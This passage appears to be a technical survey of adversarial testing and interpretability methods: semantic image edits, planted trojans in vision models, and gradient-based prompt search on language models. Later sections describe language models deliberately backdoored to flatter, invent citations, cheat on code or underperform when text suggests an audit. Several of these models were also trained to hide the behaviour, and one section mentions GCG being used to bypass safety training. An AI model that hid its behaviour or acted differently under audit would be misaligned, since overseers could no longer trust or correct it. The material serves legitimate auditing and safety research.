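A patch adds something to a picture, whereas a semantic attack changes a property of the scene, such as an object's pose or material, the weather, or the surroundings. Earlier researchers often made these changes with simulators, which can vary only what their designers built in. With text-conditioned generators, a tester can describe the change in ordinary language, such as a dust storm or a wooden bus.

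Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, write the task as

$$\text{find } x_{\text{adv}}\in\mathcal{S}(\text{Text})\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathcal{M}(x_{\text{adv}})\in A_{\text{Text}}.$$

$\mathcal{S}(\text{Text})$ is the set of images that match the description, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model under attack, and $A_{\text{Text}}$ is the set of outputs that would be wrong for that description. This replaces the perturbation budget with a condition on meaning, which is much harder to check than pixel distance.

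One way to look for such an image is to use the model's loss to steer the generator toward a mistake, as Hu and colleagues do. The other is to make ordinary edits without using the model to choose them, then see which ones cause errors. The second way is less likely to find rare failures, but it gives a better estimate of how much a given change matters.

### Testing a driving model one feature at a time

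SeFaR, a testing method from Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, uses ordinary edits and chooses new ones according to the errors it finds. It starts from a written requirement, such as: if a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front and in the same lane, the car must not accelerate. The first half is the precondition $\phi_x$, and the second is the postcondition $\phi_y$. For a model $N$, an image $x$ and an edit $\Delta$ that changes an irrelevant feature $f$, SeFaR tests whether

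$$\big(\phi_x(x)\Rightarrow\phi_y(N(x))\big)\;\Rightarrow\;\big(\phi_x(\Delta(x,f))\Rightarrow\phi_y(N(\Delta(x,f)))\big).$$

A model that meets the requirement on the original image should still meet it after the edit, for example when the color of the vehicle in front is changed.

The user arranges the irrelevant features in trees. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and color, and color branches into black, green, blue and unspecified others. The search then works down the trees:

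1. Start with 100 images on which the model meets the requirement.
2. Have a diffusion-based editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, change the chosen feature in ten different ways per image, leaving the rest of the scene alone.
3. Run the model on the 1,000 edited images and record the errors.
4. Have a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, compare each failed image with its original and list the differences.
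5. Group descriptions with similar meanings, so that "blue" and "dark blue" count together, and test the most common differences in the next round.

The first round replaced the whole vehicle. Later rounds separated vehicle type from color and then tested individual colors. Step 4 also turned up teal, which was not in the user's tree.

Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving model trained in a simulator, an obstacle detector for an experimental rover, and a model that finds large rocks in photographs from Mars. The table gives some of their results.

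| Requirement | Edited feature | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Don't accelerate toward a close vehicle | Green vehicle | 39.7% |
| | Blue vehicle | 11.3% |
| | Truck | 10.5% |
| | Green truck | 25.5% |
| Don't steer left from the leftmost lane | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and pole together | 51.3% |
| Detect big rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |

The researchers conclude that combined changes make the model more vulnerable, but their results don't clearly show this. If lighting and the pole caused errors independently, changing both would produce errors in about 48% of tests, close to the observed 51.3%. Green trucks also caused fewer errors than green vehicles overall.

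They also report an average failure rate of 16.3%, but this excludes several combinations of requirement and feature for which the first round found no errors. The average therefore doesn't estimate how often harmless changes cause these models to fail.

### Editing attributes for segmentation models

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so testing it on new photographs requires someone to draw the correct outlines. In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this by editing photographs that already have outlines. One model describes the photograph, a language model changes a single attribute in the description, and a diffusion model edits the picture to match. The method keeps shapes fixed while it changes color, material, weather or artistic style, so that the old labels stay valid.

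They tested 13 segmentation models on edited versions of Pascal VOC and COCO-Stuff. Models were scored by mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, this measure divides the area that the predicted and correct regions share by the total area they cover, then averages the results across classes. If a model marks 80 pixels as "bus", the bus occupies 100, and 60 pixels are in both, the score for that class is $60/120$, or 50%. The table gives averages over the 13 models.

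| Images | Pascal VOC | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 84.43% | 44.58% |
| Regenerated without an edit | 83.19% | 43.89% |
| Color changed | 80.47% | 41.92% |
| Material changed | 60.04% | 39.15% |
| Weather changed | 79.64% | 37.47% |
| Style changed | 76.15% | 35.59% |

On Pascal VOC, changing the material lowered the score by 23 points compared with the regenerated images, far more than any other edit. Yin and colleagues conclude that material is the hardest appearance change for every model and suggest that the models depend on texture. Their COCO-Stuff averages don't support the general claim, since weather and style changes lowered scores more than material changes did. Shrinking or moving objects, which the researchers scored separately, had little effect, lowering the Pascal VOC average by at most about three points.

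Tests on edited images can also show that a training method has made a model worse in a way that an ordinary test would miss. Adding AugMix, a method that trains on mixtures of distorted images, raised one model's score on the regenerated Pascal VOC images from 87.52% to 91.58%, but lowered its score on images with changed materials from 61.52% to 56.79%.

### When the generated image is to blame

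A model may fail on an edited picture because the editor changed something else. Yin and colleagues found that earlier editing methods often altered the background near the object. Their own method restores the background at every step of the diffusion process:

$$z_t^*\leftarrow M\odot z_t^*+(1-M)\odot z_t.$$

Here $z_t^*$ is the edited image in the diffusion model's internal form, $z_t$ is the corresponding original, and the mask $M$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.

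The regenerated images in the table provide a second check. They passed through the diffusion model without any edit and lowered the average Pascal VOC score by only 1.24 points, so processing alone can't explain a drop of 23 points. This control doesn't detect unintended changes to the object itself. When the researchers asked for wood, for example, the object might also turn brown. But color edits lowered the score by less than three points on average, so the new color probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

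Yin and colleagues also remove doubtful images and pixels before scoring. They run another segmentation model on the edited pictures and discard pixels where its loss is more than twice, or less than half, the usual loss for that class. This can distort the result, because a high loss may mean either that the generator drew something badly or that the edit exposed a real weakness. The researchers acknowledge this and chose the limits to avoid removing too much.

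For SeFaR, the vision-language model's comparison can reveal unintended changes but may miss some. A control like Yin and colleagues' would have the editor redraw each picture without changing the feature. Changing the whole background caused no errors for four of the driving requirements, which is indirect evidence that the editor's style alone doesn't always cause errors.

Editing an image can also make it an invalid example. If the vehicle in front disappears, accelerating is no longer an error. Mozumder and colleagues trained separate classifiers to check whether the precondition still held, and found that it held in 93.4% of edited images on average. For the driving model, the figure was 91.3%, which leaves 8.7% in doubt. That is nearly as high as the failure rate for trucks, so invalid images might account for many of the truck errors if the model failed on those same images. They are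 much less likely to explain the 39.7% failure rate for green vehicles.

The checking classifiers make mistakes too. In one test of how the driving model responds to a green traffic light, only 71.4% of images with altered trees passed the check. The researchers looked at samples and judged that the classifiers were too strict, because the roads and surrounding objects had not changed. They also note that the green light was hard to see in some of the original images. If a person can't confirm the light, neither the classifiers' judgment nor the researchers' is reliable.

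Sometimes a class has no clear boundary. A horse made of wood might reasonably count as a statue, yet its label in the benchmark is still "horse". Hu and colleagues propose using a taxonomy of labels to decide which answers differ enough to count as errors. The disguised patches from 2021 had a similar problem. One patch meant to produce the answer "pufferfish" clearly showed a crane, but with a pufferfish's colors and patterns. Casper and colleagues suspect that shrinking the patch hid the details of the crane and left the pufferfish pattern, in which case the network's answer was less strange than it seemed.

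A hidden pattern is the hardest fault to notice, and the risk of one is greatest when the search uses the model's own loss. Hu and colleagues point out that such a search may fool the generator instead of the model under attack, producing an image that no longer matches the text. At each step, their method roughly predicts the finished picture with a few rounds of noise removal and uses that prediction to choose the direction of attack. It also generates an unattacked picture for comparison and limits how much the attacked one can differ from it. This helps keep the content recognizable, but a small difference could still contain a pattern that people overlook.

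Ordinary edits don't involve a deliberate search for such patterns, but an editor may still add the same artifact whenever it paints a car green. The best check is again to test without the generator. The driving model learned from a simulator, so testers could render the same road twice and change only the paint on the vehicle ahead. If the model still accelerated toward green cars, they could investigate whether it had confused them with a green light.

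## How reliably do these methods lead people to a known fault?

Someone who studies a set of patches and concludes that a network mistakes a bee with colorful balls for a fly has no list of the network's actual faults to check this against. A copy/paste test can confirm that one object causes the error, but it can't show how many faults the search missed. Sensible-looking results are also weak evidence, because some methods produce them regardless of what the network has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists studies in which interpretability methods found apparently meaningful components, or whole explanations, in networks with random weights.

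Researchers can test interpretability methods against a known fault by planting a trojan, which makes a model produce a specific wrong output in response to a specific trigger. Because they know the trigger, they can mark an interpretation right or wrong. Security researchers worry most about triggers that people can't see, but Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted visible ones and tested which methods helped people find them.

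### Twelve planted faults

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 for two more passes over ImageNet after tampering with a few of the training examples. For a patch trojan, they pasted a small picture into the image and changed the label. For a style trojan, they redrew the whole photograph in another texture, such as jellybeans. For an object trojan, they used a detector to find photographs that already contained the object and changed only the labels.

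| Type | Triggers | Images altered per trojan | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0% to 98.0% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0% to 100% |
| Object | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 1 in 1,500 | 30.8% to 42.8% |

One in 3,000 is only about 430 of ImageNet's training images. The fork trojan makes the network label photographs containing a fork "cicada". It works 30.8% of the time, the lowest rate of the twelve. Casper and colleagues think object trojans may be the most realistic type, since any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way. Half of the patch and style trojans work on any photograph, and the rest only on one class. The green star, for example, makes the network label a wallet "orangutan" but should not affect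 other pictures. Planting all twelve trojans lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by 2.9 percentage points.

### Can a saliency map point to the trigger?

The saliency test helped the methods by giving them images that already contained the trigger, which a real debugger may not have. The researchers tried 16 methods that score each pixel's importance. Ten use input gradients, and six alter the picture and record how the output changes. The test covered only patch trojans, where the researchers knew which pixels the trigger occupied. Across 100 images, they measured the correlation between each method's pixel scores and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network.

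Most of the methods struggled to beat the edge detector, on both the ResNet-50 and an older architecture, VGG-19. Five did modestly better on average. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture in turn, beat it consistently, and occlusion is well suited to finding a single compact patch. Casper and colleagues note that it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

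The scoring may be a little unfair to the other methods. If the network recognizes the smiley by its eyes and mouth, a map that marks only those pixels is correct but correlates poorly with the full square. The test shows that these maps seldom outline a trigger, but that doesn't necessarily mean they misdescribe the network.

### Can people recognize the trigger from synthetic images?

For the main test, the researchers assumed that nobody has a picture of the trigger. They compared nine methods that construct or search for images meant to push the network toward the wrong label. Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that worked best. They recruited ten separate groups of 100 participants. Nine groups each saw one method's images, and the tenth saw the images from all nine methods. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options,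 so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The methods included feature-level attacks, which adjust an image generator's hidden activations, and a new variant that retrains the generator. SNAFUE searched for natural images that resemble the synthetic patches. TABOR came from security research, where its designers used it to recover triggers a few pixels in size. The rest were pixel-by-pixel adversarial patches and four forms of feature visualization. These four maximized either the score of the wrong class or hidden neurons that feed into it, and they built the image either from wave patterns or with a small painting network. The table shows the share of correct answers. Each of the three columns for trojan types averages the paper's results for four trojans.

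| Method | Fork | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-level attack | 98% | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Feature-level attack, retrained generator | 1% | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 71% | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Visualization, class score, painting network | 83% | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 90% | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Visualization, hidden neurons, painting network | 39% | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
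| TABOR | 1% | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Visualization, class score, waves | 10% | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Visualization, hidden neurons, waves | 6% | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| All nine together | 88% | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The three best methods came from adversarial attack research, but people found the right answer less than half the time with each of them. Showing people all nine sets of images raised the average by only two points over the best single method, which was not a significant difference. On some trojans, the extra images made people less accurate. For the strawberry trojan, 69% answered correctly with the retrained generator's images alone and 35% with all nine sets. When the methods disagree, a debugger who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which one is right.

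The results for the fork show how erratic the methods are. Almost everyone recognized it from the ordinary feature-level attack, but only 1% did from the retrained generator. That is far below what guessing would produce, so the generator's images must have looked like one of the wrong options. A failed search can therefore mislead people rather than just leave them uncertain.

No method was generally successful on style trojans, although the trojans themselves work at least 82% of the time. The highest score on any one style trojan was 45%, for TABOR on jellybeans. Several of the methods make a patch for one part of the image, whereas a style changes all of it. The researchers had adapted TABOR to cover the whole image for these trojans, which may be why it scored highest.

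### Can a model replace the participants?

Recruiting 1,000 people is expensive, so Casper and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the same questions. Its average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21% across the nine methods, while the participants' scores ranged from 12% to 47%. CLIP did very well on a few trojans, with confidence reaching 95% on the sandwich for one method's images, but its confidence never exceeded 5% on the fork.

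Some of the gap may come from a difference in procedure. People saw ten images together and could combine what they noticed, while for seven of the nine methods CLIP scored each image separately and the researchers averaged its confidence. They concluded that human trials remained the best standard.

### What does a score on planted faults mean?

Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, so finding one may be much easier than finding a natural fault. But among their twelve trojans, strength doesn't explain which ones people recognized. Object trojans work least often and were the easiest to recognize, while style trojans work almost every time and were the hardest. Part of this may be due to the survey, which offered words as answers for the objects and reference images for the patches and styles.

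The multiple-choice format matters more, because someone who sees a vague metal shape may pick "fork" from a list of eight even if they would not have thought of forks on their own. The methods also received the wrong label in advance and, for trojans that affect only one class, that class too. Someone checking an ordinary ImageNet network would have 1,000 possible wrong labels to investigate and no list of answers.

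Twelve trojans is also a very small sample. With 100 people per group, each individual score has a standard error of at most five points, but results vary so much between trojans that estimates for faults in general are less certain. If we treat the twelve as a random sample of possible trojans, the best method's 47% has a standard error of about 11 points, which is too large to rank the top four methods with any confidence.

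### A competition with secret triggers

A follow-up competition, reported in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), removed the list of answers for part of the task. One challenge was to beat 49% on the original human test. The report attributes that score to the best method, but it belongs to all nine methods together. Yun and colleagues set a new record with a modified version of the retrained generator, but style trojans remained unsolved.

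The other challenge was to name four secret object triggers by any means. Five entries submitted guesses.

| Secret trigger | Wrong label | How often it works | Correct entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24.2% | 5 of 5 |
| Carrot | Drum | 32.2% | 3 of 5 |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 17.6% | 4 of 5 |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40.0% | 3 of 5 |

These results are better than the multiple-choice scores would suggest, even though the entrants had to come up with the answers themselves. But the entrants were specialists with months to work, while the multiple-choice scores came from members of the public answering a survey. Yun and colleagues found all four triggers, and so did Nicolson, using TextCAVs. TextCAVs came only third in the human test, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, so a method can evidently work better for an expert than for the public.

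TextCAVs translates a word into a direction in the network's activations and measures how much moving in that direction raises a class score. Nicolson looked for the trojan by finding words that affected the tampered network more than an untampered one. Yun and colleagues also compared the two networks. This comparison seriously limits what the result shows, because someone debugging a natural fault has no clean copy of the network. Comparing against a clean copy also filters out the ordinary associations that make debugging hard.

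The entry using SNAFUE found the spoon but answered "barrel" for the drum and "boxing gloves" for the punching bag. Both answers are reasonable associations that the network may well have learned from ordinary photographs, but they counted as wrong in the competition because the answer key covered only planted faults.

### Later tests on vision models

Other benchmarks plant the fault in a dataset by making each class appear mostly with one irrelevant attribute, such as a background. A method must retrieve images that show the attribute, and its score is the share of its top ten that do (*ConceptScope*, 2025). *GH-ESD* (2025) lists perfect scores for three earlier methods on Waterbirds, where some birds appear mostly on land backgrounds and others mostly on water. On NICO++, which has more complex correlations, the best of those three scored between 0.60 and 0.67. The fault is less certain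 to be present in these tests than in trojan tests, because a network trained on such data may not have learned to rely on the attribute.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues avoided that problem in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) by assembling 130 models from existing parts. One component detects an object, such as a bird, and a second checks for an attribute, such as a beach. If the attribute is missing, the system lowers the bird score by a set amount. Each model's reliance on its attribute is certain because it is written in as a rule, but such a rule may be simpler than anything a network learns.

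In this test, an AI agent replaces the human investigator. The agent proposes an attribute that the tested model may rely on, generates and edits pictures to test the idea, and revises its conclusion when the model's scores don't match its predictions. When the tested model relied strongly on an attribute, a language model acting as judge preferred the agent's descriptions to those of three rival methods in about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

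Tests on models with two faults were more revealing. The agent found both attributes in four of the five models that needed both, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, but in only one of the five that accepted either. Li and colleagues suggest that it stopped looking once it had one good explanation. People would be prone to the same error, and the 2023 benchmark couldn't detect it because every question had one right answer.

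### Planted behaviors in language models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They trained each behavior from either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

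With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which has another model write many passages of raw text for the target to continue outside the chat format. Tools that inspect activations did worse than this tool, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. They did help with one behavior, skepticism about AI regulation, where success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8, but three other tools reached 14 or 15 on the same behavior.

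A tool could also produce the right clue without leading its user to the right answer. In a model trained to cheat on impossible programming problems, the sparse autoencoder picked out features related to their format, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. This is a good reason to score a method by what its user concludes, as the 2023 study did.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also argues that the training method strongly affects how interpretable a planted behavior is. In its tests on a language model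 with a billion parameters, sparse autoencoders gave a signal above the noise level for only one of twelve versions, and barely (0.062 against 0.057). If a benchmark's faults are all planted in the same way, as they were within each type in the 2023 benchmark, its results may therefore reflect how the faults were planted as much as how well the tested method works.

The record of a model's known fault can also be wrong. Before using 13 AuditBench models, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether each showed its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an untampered Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. Since the comparison model was a Qwen model, the 13 were probably the smaller Qwen versions that Sheshadri and colleagues released, not the Llama models behind their main results.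 The threshold is strict, and the fork trojan, at 30.8%, would have failed it. But if a model hardly ever shows its planted behavior, an investigator who reports finding nothing may be describing it correctly.

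## How were attack algorithms reused to study language models?

The attacks on images described so far work by taking many small steps, which is possible because a picture is still valid after a pixel gets slightly brighter. Text can't be changed this gradually, since no word is only slightly different from "dog" in this way. A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient gives the best direction to shift those numbers, but the shifted numbers almost never match the embedding of any token. Rounding them to the nearest token can undo the effect, as Bäuerle and Wexler found in 2018 when they tried feature visualization on BERT, an early language model.

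### Using gradients to choose replacements

Gradients can still help with text if they serve to rank possible replacements. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that reads news articles one character at a time. They represented each character as a vector with a 1 in the position for that character and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ moves the 1 from one position to another, so the change in the loss $J$ is roughly

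$$\Delta J\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}.$$

Running the network once forward and once backward gives all these derivatives, and therefore an estimate for every replacement at every position. Testing each replacement separately in a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take almost 14,000 runs. The estimates are rough because a replacement is a full step from 0 to 1, and the gradient is accurate only for small steps. Later methods therefore use the gradient to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one.

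Ebrahimi and colleagues changed a classifier's label for one article from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%, by replacing the "d" in "mood" with "P". On average, their attack needed to change about 4% of the characters. They also looked inside the network to see why such small changes worked. Inserting an exclamation mark into "past" moved its representation close to those of "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor". The network could represent any string of letters, so a misspelled word could end up near unrelated words with similar spellings.

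Replacing whole words is harder, because changing "good" to "bad" in a film review also changes the correct answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues limited replacements with rules meant to preserve the meaning, and could then fool a word-based classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had labelled correctly.

### What universal triggers showed about datasets

An attack on one text may exploit something peculiar to that text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for a short sequence of tokens that causes the same error on almost any input. For a trigger $t_{\text{adv}}$ and a wrong answer $\tilde y$, they minimized

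$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[L(\tilde y,\,f(t_{\text{adv}};t))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the collection of texts and $f(t_{\text{adv}};t)$ is the model's output when the trigger comes before the text. At each step, they averaged the gradient over a batch of texts and used it to rank replacements for each token in the trigger.

One target was SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" to the start of the second sentence lowered accuracy on the "implies" pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less in all three models tested. One of those models was not used in the search that found the word.

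Other researchers had already found that certain words in SNLI's second sentences go with certain labels. Wallace and colleagues checked whether the triggers exploited this by calculating the pointwise mutual information between each word $w$ and label $y$,

$$\log\frac{p(w,y)}{p(w)\,p(y)},$$

which is high when the two occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nobody" had the highest value of any word for the "contradicts" label. The researchers then skipped the search and simply added other words with high values. In one model, accuracy on the "implies" pairs fell to 2.26% with "no" and 1.45% with "tv".

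The result for "tv" is the clearest evidence of a dataset bias, because "tv" doesn't negate anything. A person might read "nobody" or "no" as a clumsy negation, which would make "contradicts" a reasonable answer.

The failed attacks also gave clues about how the models choose their answers. No trigger reliably made the models answer "implies". Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models give this answer when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't create that overlap for every pair.

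Researchers attacked models that answer a question by selecting a phrase from a paragraph. They put a string of words containing a false answer, such as "new york", in front of every paragraph and optimized the words around the false answer. The model chose "new york" for 46.7% of "where" questions. When they replaced it with "los angeles" and kept the other words, the model chose "los angeles" for 49.2%, so the surrounding words mattered more than the particular city.

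Shortening each question to its first word raised the success rate to 100% for "who", "when" and "where". The question "where?" has no single correct answer, so these responses aren't really errors. But the model always chose the planted place over any in the paragraph, which suggests that it relied heavily on matching the type of answer and on cues near the answer. Word associations alone didn't explain this, because triggers made from words that often appear near correct answers worked little better than the false answer by itself.

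The method was less informative about the language model GPT-2. A six-token trigger made the model produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples, but the trigger was nonsense and did not clearly show why it worked.

### Searching for a prompt and its output together

Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, turned the search into a way to audit a model before release. An auditor often knows what kind of failure to look for but not the exact words. The auditor therefore writes a score $\phi(x,o)$ for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$, which is high when, for example, the prompt is French and the output is English. The search then looks for

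$$\max_{x,o}\;\phi(x,o)+\lambda\log p(o\mid x).$$

The second term rewards outputs that the model is likely to produce from the prompt. If the whole output has a probability of at least one half, each of its tokens must be the most likely one at that point, so the model will produce the output when it always picks the most likely token.

Earlier search methods handled the output badly. Changing an output token affects both its own probability given the preceding text and the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The gradient at the token captures only the second effect, so it is zero for the last token. Jones and colleagues' algorithm, ARCA, calculates the first effect directly from the model's predicted probabilities. It estimates the second from gradients averaged over several random tokens, then evaluates the most promising candidates exactly.

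The researchers tested ARCA on GPT-2 and GPT-J, both small models by 2023 standards. When they searched for prompts that led GPT-2 to name a particular US senator, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 58% for an earlier method, AutoPrompt. When the task was only to find a harmless prompt with some toxic continuation, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt found none.

Some of the results were plain factual errors, such as when GPT-2 continued "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas. Others are harder to judge. GPT-2 continued "Russia USPS chairman" with Ed Markey, which Jones and colleagues also count as a factual error, but the prompt has no correct continuation.

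The searches also exploited flaws in the score. When the researchers used a neural network to measure toxicity, ARCA found text that the network wrongly rated as toxic, so they replaced the network with a simpler score for each token. To get more natural prompts, they rewarded probable text and fixed the opening words. Of 100 prompts that produced toxic comments from GPT-2, 20 also produced toxic text from the larger GPT-3. As with PGD, a failed search doesn't prove that the model is safe.

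In 2023, Zou and colleagues used the same kind of search to get around the safety training of language models.

### Feature visualization with text

Their algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), then became a tool for interpretability. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) adapted it to search for text that increases the activation of a neuron, or of any other direction inside the model, instead of text that produces the output an attacker wants. They called this text version of feature visualization "dreaming", an older name for the technique, because the result isn't visual.

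Maximizing activation alone gives gibberish. The researchers therefore added a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable:

$$L_\lambda(t)=f(t)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}H\big(m(t_{\le i}),t_{i+1}\big).$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation for a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the language model $m$ gives the next token a low probability. Twelve-token passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a typical probability of about 2.5% per token.

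Nobody knows in advance how strong the penalty $\lambda$ should be for a given neuron. The algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), tries eight strengths at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. Use gradients to shortlist 512 replacement tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, changing one randomly chosen token in each to a token from the shortlist.
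4. Run the model on all 256 copies and keep the best one for each of the eight penalty strengths.
5. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt and continue from there, so that the search is less likely to get stuck.

The result is a range of prompts, from fairly natural text with moderate activation to nonsense with very high activation. No prompt in the final set is both less natural and lower in activation than another.

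### The "example" neuron

The best-documented case is neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The researchers ran EPO on it 60 times. These are some of the prompts it produced.

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" | 3.81 | 6.71 |
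| "Select Correspond with Source (For exampl," | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| "arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "following column: Thedate\*KKril%). example," | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The first and last rows show how the penalty works. At $\lambda=0.5$, the nonsense prompt in the last row scores $10.16-4.08=6.08$ and the ordinary sentence in the first row scores 5.60, so the search ranks the nonsense higher. At $\lambda=1$, the scores are 2.00 and 3.86, and the ranking reverses.

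The neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples, including misspellings such as "exmaple" and the Spanish word "ejemplo". Prompts that combine several cues, such as "i.e." and "for example", activate it especially strongly, which suggests that it adds up the evidence from each.

The usual way to interpret a neuron is to run the model on a large body of text and read the passages that activate it most. Thompson and colleagues did this with 500 million tokens from the Pile and compared the top 64 passages with EPO's prompts. At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. They acknowledge that the dataset passages could have led to many of the same insights, since "i.e." and "for example" both occur in them. EPO mainly added rare misspellings and combinations that people seldom write.

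The search was also unreliable. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, depending on the random starting prompts. Activations above 5 come mainly from example phrases, but many other kinds of text produce activations up to that level. Someone who ran the search once and got 2.4 could easily have reached a different conclusion about the neuron.

A second neuron, in layer 3, had no clear meaning even at its highest activations. It responded to words for components, to numbers in lists and to the word "depending". The researchers also tested random directions at seven layers. EPO's prompts activated these directions more strongly than any passage in 100 million tokens of the Pile, but when the researchers excluded prompts with a cross-entropy above 6, the dataset passages activated them slightly more strongly.

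### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, June 2025) introduced a set of 715 tasks to compare these methods. In 205 of them, the goal is to activate a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. In another 500, the goal is to change one sentence in a short story so that the model predicts a different word later. The last ten use models trained to misbehave when a trigger is present, and the method has to find the trigger.

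The researchers also tried to improve EPO in two ways. EPO-Assist periodically asks GPT-4o to write new versions of the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second model rewrite much of the rest. The table shows how often each method activated a feature more strongly than two alternatives: the dataset text that activates it most, and prompts GPT-4o wrote after seeing that text and a description of the feature. The figures are for 102 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model.

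| Method | Beats dataset text | Beats GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | 97% |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 99% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 99% |
| GCG | 69% | 82% |

The comparison included only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which put GCG at a disadvantage because it has no fluency penalty. The upper limit still allows very strange text. The paper's averages are less useful than these win rates because a score of 1 is supposed to be the strongest activation in the dataset, yet one dataset passage scores 35.38.

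In one case, a misleading, automatically written label for a feature led GPT-4o to write the wrong kind of prompt. The EPO methods showed that the feature mostly responds to the number "1".

On the story tasks, GPT-4o beat EPO 87.5% of the time, though GPT-4o had the advantage of being told the target word. EPO also tended to find shortcuts. In one story, economists judge a healthcare plan, and the task was to make "rash" more likely than "sound" as their verdict. EPO produced a nonsensical sentence about shingles, fever and headaches, which made "rash" more likely, but in the sense of a skin condition. In 8 of 20 stories that Graham and colleagues checked by hand, EPO had inserted the target word itself.

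The trigger tasks were the hardest. Some of the models gave wrong answers to science questions whenever a password was present. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of a sample of about 50 outputs and never recovered a longer one. If the behavior appears only when the whole password is present, changing one token at a time gives no signal to guide the search.

The search worked much better with an internal target. One model answered wrongly when the text suggested an audit. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect such text from the model's activations, then used EPO to find prompts that maximized activation along the classifier's direction. These prompts caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. But training the classifier required examples of the trigger, which an investigator looking for an unknown fault would not have.

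### ADAPT and the cost of fluency

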